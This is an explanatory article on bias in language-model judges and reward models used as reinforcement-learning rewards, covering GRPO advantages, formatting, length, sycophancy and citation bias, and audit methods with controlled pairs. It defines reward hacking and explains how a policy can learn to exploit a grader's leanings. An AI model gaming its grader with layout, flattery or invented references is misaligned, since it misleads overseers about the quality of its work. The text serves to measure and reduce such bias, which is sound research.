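# Bias in language-model judges used as reward signals: style, mainstream viewpoints and the grading of citations

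## How a model's grade becomes a reward, and what counts as bias in it

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, answers the same question several times. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code. Many other tasks, such as explaining a tax rule or summarizing a meeting, have no single correct answer to check against, so developers now use a second language model to grade the answers.

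The grade depends on the answer's content. It also depends, to a degree that varies between graders, on the answer's length, layout and tone, how familiar its wording is, whether it names sources, and sometimes which side of a dispute it takes. On a leaderboard, this misranks a few systems. In training, the damage can grow because, throughout the run, the policy moves in whatever direction raises the grade.

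Developers use two kinds of grader. A judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. A reward model is trained on preference data, usually records of which of two answers people liked better, to output one number for an answer.

### The 2023 precedent

Prompted judges became common practice after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested them systematically against human votes. They wanted to evaluate chat assistants, not train them. People clearly preferred the new assistants to the raw models they were built on, yet multiple-choice benchmarks barely separated the two. Open-ended questions had no reference answers, older automatic measures that count overlapping words did not work on them, and human votes were slow and expensive to collect. The team wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench,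 and collected answers from six models. They then compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students.

On first-turn questions where neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance. This is good evidence that a strong judge could replace a human voter in comparing the chat models of 2023, but it applies less well to training. Agreement ranged from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. In reinforcement learning, the answers being compared come from one policy, so they are probably more like the close pairs.

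Judges were soon used for training as well as ranking. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), AlpacaFarm, also from 2023, used a judge's verdicts in place of human feedback in simulated training. Later systems put the judge directly inside the reinforcement-learning loop. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that researchers building such systems have usually used a single model as the judge and treated it as a fixed implementation detail. Any leanings that model has then affect every reward in the run.

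### Ways of asking for a grade

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge's evaluation as whatever the language model generates from the material under evaluation joined to a context, normally a prompt template. Under this broad definition, the judge receives layout, tone and argument in the same stream of text, with no separate channel for quality.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Gu and colleagues report that judges match people more closely in this format than when they give scores. But the format requires many comparisons. Sixteen answers to one question make 120 pairs, and a careful user judges each pair in both orders because the order can decide the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 returned a consistent result only 65% of the time.

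In single-answer scoring, the judge model scores each answer in one call, typically on a scale from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues warned that this method can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge model.

In grading against a reference, the judge's prompt includes a reference solution. GPT-4 was tested on ten mathematics questions, each with the answers shown in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

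A rubric is a list of written criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score a few dimensions such as accuracy and coherence separately, from atomic rubrics, which break the task into yes-or-no propositions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a list into a reward by a weighted average:

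reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds criterion j satisfied and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is its weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls the answer should avoid 0.9. An answer that meets two essential criteria and an optional one but misses an important one would score 2.3/3.0, or about 0.77. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score.

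Gunjal and colleagues also compared several of these formats as training rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the reward was a bare score from the judge, 31.7% when the judge scored against a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge gave an overall score guided by a question-specific rubric. In the paper's main experiments, gpt-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could reflect grading biases shared by training and test. Those biases less easily explain why the rubric-trained models also improved on a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers.

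A rubric does not by itself keep style out of the grade. Gunjal and colleagues included "response is concise" among the generic criteria they tried. If a developer includes that criterion, the judge is supposed to give a long answer a lower grade. The lower grade is a fault only if nobody asked for brevity, or if the judge marks the answer down for its length under a different criterion, such as accuracy.

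### What a reward model does differently

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people preferred. The usual statistical model, which *Generative Reward Models* (2024) sets out, is that of Bradley and Terry. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The developers take a language model, add a linear layer that outputs one number, and fit the model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the voters tended to pick longer answers, length helps predict their votes, and the fitted reward will rise with length. The developers cannot instruct the model to ignore length.

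A judge, by contrast, gets its leanings from its general training and its prompt. A developer can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, whereas changing a reward model requires new data or retraining. A judge can also write out its reasons, though this takes computing time. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with a "probe" judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that generates its verdicts as text, the score reached 0.594 and grading took 10.7 times as long.

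A reward model typically scores each answer alone, so it can't be tested for bias by swapping the order of two answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that five of the nine tests in CALM, a published collection of bias tests for judges, do not apply to reward models, either for this reason or because they refer to answers by label. Both judges and reward models can still be tested for biases related to length, formatting and wording.

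### From grades to updates: GRPO

Much current work turns these grades into training updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It proceeds as follows.

1. The policy samples a group of G answers to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16.
2. The grader scores each answer, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each of them.
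4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The outcome is the answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.
5. It updates the policy. Every token (word or word fragment) of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Two further terms limit how far the policy can move.

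An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need this second model because the other answers in the group provide the comparison. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits reward models, which are themselves trained on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference r₁ − r₂, so the general level of the scores for a question has no meaning, and subtracting the mean discards no useful information.

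Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals σ multiplied by the contrast between the correct and the incorrect answers. With k correct answers out of G, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. It peaks when the group splits evenly and is zero when all answers are right or all are wrong, so a unanimous group contributes nothing to the update.

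### Quality, bias and noise in one score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term combines all the judge's systematic leanings, and the noise term covers whatever changes when the same judge grades the same answer again. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term during training while average true quality stalls or falls. The equation is a simplification, because a judge may lean on layout more heavily when it cannot follow the argument, in which case bias and quality do not simply add. No one can observe true quality directly, so in their experiments Wang and colleagues add a known bonus to an ordinary judge's score. They track both the proxy reward, which includes the bonus and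 is used for training, and the clean reward, which leaves the bonus out. The clean reward is free only of the added bias and still reflects any other leanings the ordinary judge had.

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a lenient judge adds 0.2 to every answer in a group, the mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. *ViRA* (2026) proves that stretching or compressing all the scores in a group has no effect either, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. Other biases that differ between answers to the same question do change the advantages. Formatting bias usually differs in this way, since the policy will produce some answers with headings and bullet points and some without.

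If half the answers in a group of equally good answers earn a formatting bonus of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.05 above that of the plain answers, and the standard deviation is also 0.05. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives every formatted answer an advantage of +1 and every plain one −1. With a bonus of only 0.01, the distance and the standard deviation both shrink to 0.005, so the advantages stay the same. The policy therefore learns to format from such a group exactly as it would if a checker had marked the formatted answers correct and the plain ones wrong.

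If quality varies as well, the bonus has competition. In the next group, answers B and D carry the bonus of 0.1.

| Answer | True quality | Formatting bonus | Judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.21 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.73 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.21 |

The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.206. A and B are equally good, but the formatting bonus separates their advantages by 0.1/0.206, or roughly 0.5. The quality gap between A and C accounts for a difference of about 1.9. The size of the bonus matters in this case, because a bonus of 0.01 would separate A from B by only 0.05.

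So a small bias has most of its effect on questions where the answers are equally good or the judge cannot tell them apart. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same effect for rewards that combine correctness with side signals such as length. When every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the side signal determines the advantage. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous in this way on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems. The model would learn nothing from those groups under a pure right-or-wrong reward, but if the reward also includes a judge's opinion of the presentation, they train the model on presentation.

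Noise in the grades weakens this result. Suppose repeated grades of one answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among equally good answers, a bonus of 0.01 then produces an average gap in advantage of roughly 0.2 instead of 2, while a bonus of 0.1 still produces about 1.4. Noise also causes problems. In *SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same grader scored fixed groups of answers twice. Because all the answers in a group share one mean and one standard deviation, a changed score for one answer shifted the advantages of the others, and the two gradings sometimes pushed the policy in opposing directions. Over thousands of questions, the effects of noise largely cancel out, but those of a formatting bonus add up because they are always in the same direction.

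*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division by the standard deviation for a separate reason, because it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly vary. The paper calls this a "difficulty bias" and proposes leaving the division out. This bias comes from the training algorithm, not from a judge's preferences. Without the division, the bonus of 0.1 in the equal-quality group yields advantages of ±0.05 and the bonus of 0.01 yields ±0.005, so a small bias has a small effect, though still in the same direction. How much the amplification hurts in practice is less certain. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied rewards that average many people's choices and found that the division can give one person's choice the same advantage as the unanimous choice of 40. One of its runs diverged under this scheme, but another, with a control on length,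 trained normally, so the paper describes its result as a worst case.

### Two tests for bias

The decomposition only works if someone can tell which part of a score is quality and which part is bias. Researchers use two tests to tell them apart, and the tests sometimes give different results.

One way to test for bias is to measure the judge's sensitivity to an attribute that should not affect the grade. The auditor builds a controlled pair, two answers with the same content that differ only in that attribute. If the grade changes, the judge is biased with respect to the attribute. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change. A flip alone does not show whether the original verdict was correct, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) counts only verdicts that were correct before the change, which separates bias from error.

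The test requires first deciding what should not affect the grade. The MT-Bench judge prompt, which is reprinted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), included instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It also included an instruction to consider depth and "level of detail". Because detailed answers tend to be longer, a judge that follows this instruction will often seem to be rewarding length. Only a pair of answers with equal detail and unequal length can show whether it is.

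The other test takes the rate at which the judge prefers answers with some attribute and subtracts the rate at which qualified humans prefer them. Zheng and colleagues used it to check whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had little data and controlled pairs were hard to make. It is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is the main reason to use the human comparison.

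Measuring a judge's bias by how far it differs from human judgments has a weakness, because people can share the same biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* summarises earlier experiments which found that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as language models. If a judge fell for fake references exactly as often as hurried voters did, this measure would show no bias. The comparison therefore needs qualified people, who know the subject and have time to check. High overall agreement doesn't rule out bias either. A judge can agree with people on 85% of pairs and differ from them in the same direction on nearly all of the rest, and a model trained on its grades will learn to exploit that bias.

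### Four hard cases

In instructions for setting up a home network, headings may help a reader find the right step, so a higher grade for the version with headings could reflect its quality. The sensitivity test shows that the grade changed, but not whether it should have. The human comparison can measure how much of the judge's preference is bias. If competent readers choose the version with headings 60 times in 100 and the judge chooses it 90 times, the bias is 30 percentage points. Readers would have little use for headings in an answer giving the year a treaty was signed, so the same judge would show a larger bias there. Style bias is the part of a grade that comes from form and that the task does not justify, so it has to be measured task by task.

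Two answers that reach opposite conclusions on a settled scientific question are not a controlled pair, because one of them is false. For example, large epidemiological studies have found no link between childhood vaccines and autism. A judge that marks down an answer claiming a link is doing what the developer wants, and epidemiologists would do the same. But a judge can still be biased between correct answers. It might prefer one that repeats stock reassurances to one that explains how the studies were done, or penalise an answer for accurately stating what a particular study could not rule out.

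The human comparison is unreliable on a disputed policy question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, because the preferred answer depends on who sits on the panel. A panel drawn from one country or one party would treat its own leanings as neutral. The sensitivity test works better here. The auditor compares the grades given to equally well-argued essays on opposite sides, and a systematic gap between them is a viewpoint bias. It is hard to establish that the essays are equally well argued, and preferably readers from both sides would make that judgment. The grade should still depend on whether particular facts in the essays, such as turnout figures, are correct.

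The choice of attribute matters most for references. If a medical answer cites a trial that exists and supports the claim, the citation is evidence and improves the answer. The auditor should therefore compare three versions of the answer, rather than ask only whether references raise the grade: one with the supporting reference, one with an invented or irrelevant reference, and one with none. Only the supporting reference should raise the grade. If the invented or irrelevant one raises it too, the judge has authority bias: it rewards naming a source whether or not the source supports the claim. A judge that sees only the answer often cannot tell the two kinds of reference apart, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) observes that existing judges often see only the answer.

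### What "mainstream" can mean

Critics sometimes say that language-model judges reward mainstream answers. This complaint can mean at least four different things, and an example question about stomach ulcers shows how they differ.

Majority opinion is what most people believe. Many people, for example, think stress or spicy food causes ulcers. Expert consensus is what those who have studied the evidence conclude, which is that most ulcers come from infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* or from anti-inflammatory painkillers. Typical wording concerns only phrasing. The sentence "ulcers are open sores on the lining of the stomach" is highly predictable to a language model, while an equally accurate sentence in unusual words is less so. The judge's own belief is the answer the judging model would itself have given.

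An answer can match any combination of majority opinion, typical wording and the judge's own beliefs, and each affects the grade in a different way. Majority opinion enters through preference data and through validation against ordinary voters. Zheng and colleagues present the closeness of GPT-4's verdicts to those of the majority of humans as a point in its favor, and it is one when the judge is grading a chat assistant's helpfulness. It would be a poor standard for grading claims about the cause of ulcers, where the majority can be wrong. A preference for typical wording is familiarity bias, which could lower the grade of a correct answer because its phrasing or its facts are uncommon. The judge's own belief becomes the standard whenever the judge writes its own reference answer. Zheng and colleagues used this method on mathematics. GPT-4 solved each problem independently and then graded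 with its solution in the prompt, which reduced its errors from 14 to 3. The method works when the judge can solve the problem, but it would grade essays on compulsory voting by their distance from the judge's own position.

Agreement with expert consensus is different because correctness is part of quality on a factual question, and for most questions the considered view of people who know the evidence is the best available guide to what is correct. In the decomposition, a higher grade for the answer that names the bacterium therefore counts as true quality. Developers deliberately seek this agreement. Gunjal and colleagues require rubrics to rest on expert guidance. In their HealthBench comparison, rubrics that a language model wrote with access to reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without those answers.

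Experts can be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, medical textbooks attributed ulcers to stress and excess acid, and the case for a bacterial cause met considerable resistance in the 1980s. A judge that matched answers to the textbook would have marked down a careful presentation of the new findings. Its fault would have been ignoring the evidence. The human comparison can expose this fault if specialists have time to read the dissenting answer and they credit evidence that the judge does not. The same check applies when a judge extends a consensus beyond its subject. Economists may largely agree about what a tax does to prices, but that does not settle whether a government should levy it, so an essay that accepts the economics and rejects the tax should not lose marks for its conclusion.

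## Testing a judge for preferences about style

An auditor who has decided which features of an answer should not affect the grade can use controlled pairs to measure whether they do.

1. The auditor collects questions and answers like those the judge will see in training.
2. A rewriter, usually another language model, changes one attribute of an answer, such as its layout, and leaves the rest alone.
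3. People check a sample of the rewritten answers to confirm that the content has not changed.
4. The judge gives its verdicts with and without the change, seeing each pair in both orders, and the auditor counts how many verdicts flip.
5. The auditor sends the unchanged prompts a second time and subtracts the share of verdicts that change anyway.
6. Qualified readers judge the same pairs, which shows how much of the remaining effect people share.

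### Making the pairs

The main difficulty is rewriting an answer to change one attribute without changing others. A model asked to add headings may also tidy the grammar or replace unusual words, and the judge could be reacting to that. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) followed a method called RATE and rewrote each answer twice, first to add the attribute and then to remove it from the result. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any general effect of rewriting should appear in both. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used a plain paraphrase as the control.

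Even careful rewriting changes some of the content. In the study by Ji and colleagues, two annotators checked 40 pairs for each of six rewriting styles and found the scientific substance intact in 97.5% of the plain paraphrases but only 87.5% of the most hyped versions. If a judge changed its verdict on 10% of the most hyped versions, altered content could explain all of the changes.

A language model can do the checking more cheaply, but with less coverage. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* started with 500 pairs per attribute, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the altered pairs again, and dropped every pair on which Gemini no longer agreed with the original human preference. This left between 291 and 397 pairs for each attribute checked this way. The filter removes pairs whose content was changed by mistake, but it also removes pairs whose style fooled Gemini, and those are probably the ones most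 likely to fool similar judges.

The auditor can have the judge compare two versions of the same answer, one with the attribute and one without, to measure how often it prefers the attribute when nothing else differs. Alternatively, the auditor can take a better and a worse answer, add the attribute to one of them, and see whether the judge changes its choice. This is closer to training, where answers differ in both quality and style, but the result depends on which answer has the attribute. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* explains that a judge that rewards padding goes wrong only when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that punishes padding goes wrong only when the better answer is padded. A test that pads only the worse answers will therefore miss a bias against padding.

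### A small example

Suppose an auditor has 100 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and wants to know whether headings sway the judge. Sending the same prompts twice changes 10 verdicts. Adding headings to the worse answer changes 26. The flip rate is 26%, and the part that the judge's own inconsistency does not explain is

excess = 26% − 10% = 16%.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* uses this measure and shows that it underestimates the true effect. Suppose the headings alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts, and chance changes one verdict in ten. Chance will undo about 2 of those 20 changes and change about 8 of the other 80 verdicts. The auditor sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, subtracts the 10 expected by chance, and gets 16 instead of 20. The gap is negligible for a judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts.

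The direction of the changes matters too. If 22 of the 26 verdicts moved towards the answer with headings and 4 moved away, that answer gains 18 votes in 100. If qualified readers who see the same pairs also give it 5 more votes in 100, because the headings help them follow it, the remaining 13 votes are style bias.

A hundred pairs is a small sample for estimating the excess. If chance changes and heading effects are unrelated, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 26%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* classifies an effect as a bias only when the whole interval lies above 5%, and this result would barely qualify.

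When the judge scores answers one at a time, the auditor compares scores instead of counting flips, and subtracts the difference between repeated gradings of the same text. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the auditor doesn't need to repeat the grading.

### Five features compared with human preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the direct comparison to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they used 100 questions and had GPT-4o write and rewrite the answers. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model answers. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were mostly about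 research on language processing. The graders were four reward models, all trained on a preference collection called Skywork, and three judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The paper defines two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the grader's choice differs from the majority vote of three people. With R′ for the version that has more of the feature, R for the other version, and 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, they are

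skew = (1/N) Σ 1[grader prefers R′ᵢ]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[grader prefers R′ᵢ] − 1[people prefer R′ᵢ]|

Skew should equal the rate at which people prefer the feature, which need not be 50%. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, the largest skew in the study, but people liked structure about as much. The models' preference for length shows bias more clearly, because they chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people chose it only 33.7% of the time. Their skew for jargon was 47.5%, which is close to 50% but still indicates bias because the human rate was 20.9%.

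The three judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs, so matching the human rate does not guarantee agreement on individual pairs. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' miscalibration was 39.4%. Some of this miscalibration is noise in the human votes. Agreement between annotators ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness, where the annotators were three of the researchers.

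The pairs also don't isolate each feature as well as the design intends. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds two claims, that sessions should last at least 30 minutes and that cortisol falls. In its example for vagueness, the vague answer sorts its claims under labels such as "Diverse Applications", so a grader might choose it for its layout. The paper prints the same prompt, word for word, for removing list structure and for removing flattery, which may be a copying error. If the researchers did use that prompt for list structure, both texts in a structure pair may contain lists.

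Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a given feature, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time if the feature was structure and 54.4% of the time if it was jargon. On the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. The researchers conclude that training turned slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences. Their evidence fits this account best for jargon, which both the training labels and the reward models favour. It does not explain the preference for length, because the training labels had about the same relationship to length as the new human votes, which went against the longer answer.

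The researchers also tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature cut the average gap between the reward models' skew and the human rate from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Miscalibration fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The 95% interval for the change excludes zero only for vagueness (down 22.7 points) and jargon (down 17.0). Miscalibration on length fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −17.8 to +11.0. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and sycophancy, probably because the new pairs always put the feature on the losing answer, even where people had no objection to it. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The experiment shows that data can shift these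 preferences, but it does not establish that the original imbalance created them.

### When the worse answer has the better style

A preference between two equally good versions may be harmless if it disappears when one answer is clearly better. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tests whether it does, using pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled preferences. For seven attributes of wording and layout, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the attribute from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Five other tests covered the order of the answers, remarks inserted around them, and statements of gender or race. The researchers tested eleven judges and seven reward models and measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

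| Grader | All tests (%) | Length (%) | Formatting (%) | Order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0, trained as a judge | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | n/a |
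| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, reward model | 20.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 | n/a |

The reward model in the last row is one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. As a group, those four favored list structure about as much as people do. On JudgeBiasBench, this model changed nearly half of its correct verdicts to wrong ones when the worse answer had better formatting. The two studies altered formatting in different ways, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a preference people share can still outweigh quality in a grader's verdicts. People would need to vote on the JudgeBiasBench pairs to show whether formatting outweighs quality for them too.

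A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs does not predict this weakness well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and another reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, judged 83.0% and 83.1% of the unaltered pairs correctly, but after the changes the first lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the second lost 23.3%. Three of the four models in the study that were trained specifically to judge lost between 32% and 42% of their correct verdicts, more than most of the general-purpose models.

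The low figures at the top of the table probably overstate the bias of the strongest graders, because the measure ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right and does not subtract run-to-run inconsistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict changed from right to wrong in 384 of 4,504 cases and from wrong to right in 291, a net loss of about 2 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdict changed from right to wrong in 1,087 cases and from wrong to right in 118, a net loss of over 21 points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the number of changes in each direction did not differ significantly. A judge could still have a strong bias on one attribute that does not show in these totals.

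### Research ideas with added hype

Ji and colleagues studied judges that score one text at a time. Automated research systems produce far more ideas than anyone can test, so they use a judge's scores to pick which ones to pursue. The researchers' benchmark, SciStyleBench, takes 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. Each idea has 15 versions, one that keeps the original text and 14 written by DeepSeek-V3. Nine of the 15 keep the scientific substance and vary only the presentation, for instance by padding the text, sounding overconfident or stressing novelty. The other six also change the substance. Some remove most of the idea's content or add a logical flaw, and others enrich the idea.

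Six judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did so under three conditions: with no background literature, with papers from the idea's field, and with 50 papers retrieved for that particular idea.

- The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled version and that of a plain paraphrase. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from each, but those terms cancel.)
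- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of comparisons in which the version with more substance gets the higher score.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is the same share when the weaker version also has the more persuasive style.

Across the three settings, the four general-purpose judges (Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged 0.566 on the first measure, 0.504 on the second and 0.554 on the third. A tie counts as a failure on the last two measures, and judges often give two texts the same score, so these averages do not mean that the judges were guessing. The Style Bias Index averages absolute differences, so a judge that gives a text slightly different scores on different runs will appear to have a style bias even if it has none.

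The judges varied widely in how often they ranked the more substantial version first. Without background papers, Qwen3.5-4B did so in 86% of comparisons and the much larger Qwen3.5-27B in 51%. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2%, and changes of style moved its scores by 1.35 points on average. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, had a Style Bias Index of only 0.078 when given papers from the field, but it never ranked the more substantial version higher. A judge that gives nearly every idea the same score will show little sensitivity to style, so low sensitivity is a good sign only if the judge still responds to quality.

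Giving the four judges 50 retrieved papers as background reading reduced their average Style Bias Index from 0.73 to 0.32 (calculated from the published figures). Their recognition of substance also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44, so the papers seem to have made the judges less sensitive in general.

Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points on average, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. The change in clarity scores may be partly justified, since padding can make an idea harder to follow. An idea's feasibility does not depend on how confidently someone describes it, so the change in feasibility scores is better evidence of bias. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

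### What has changed since 2024

Two studies from 2024 shaped the common view that judges prefer long, polished answers. The original CALM study ran twelve bias tests on six judges and found that several biases affected even strong judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked judges for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the systems compared, the style verdict correlated with the overall one at 0.999, correctness at 0.881 and conciseness at only 0.114. This does not show that style caused the overall verdict, since a judge that prefers an answer may rate it highly on everything.

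In their other, more direct experiment, they changed all of one system's answers in the same way and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the system's score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. Making one important fact wrong in each answer reduced it by only 13%. Compression may also have removed useful detail, but lost detail is unlikely to explain why sarcasm lowered the score more than factual errors did.

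*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, from October 2026, repeats nine of CALM's tests and adds three, which makes it possible to check how much of this still holds. The researchers tested two judges that CALM had used, five language models from 2026 and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, which makes it much cheaper to run. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. The released CALM data always shows the better answer first, which would make a judge that favours the first position look accurate, so the researchers shuffled the order. They also padded the better answers, whereas CALM had padded only the worse ones. The table gives the excess, which is the share of changed verdicts beyond the judge's own inconsistency.

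| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Five judges of 2026 (%) | Eight typed decision models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Giving one answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from the five 2026 language models tested (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), none of which met the study's criterion for a bias on this test. All eight typed decision models met it, even though two are built on Qwen3.8-27B. The study did not establish whether the extra training, the missing explanation or the form of the request brings the bias back. An auditor who replaces a judge with a cheaper model derived from it should therefore rerun the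 tests.

All five 2026 judges still show verbosity bias, but in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it was padded. The 2026 judges hardly react when the worse answer is padded, and they choose the better answer less often when it is padded. This may not be entirely a bias. The judges disobeyed an instruction to ignore length, but padding can make a good answer less clear, and no human readers compared these pairs. Someone using such a judge as a reward can no longer assume that it will favour longer answers, at least when the extra length is empty padding. The test does not show how these judges treat extra length that adds detail.

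Judges' reaction to tone has not weakened. The test rewrites one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice, and nearly all the harm occurs when the rewritten answer is the better one. In those cases, the 2026 judges ruled against the better answer 55% to 77% of the time. This agrees with the penalty for sarcasm that Feuer and colleagues found. But some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so some may have made the answer less clear as well as changing its tone.

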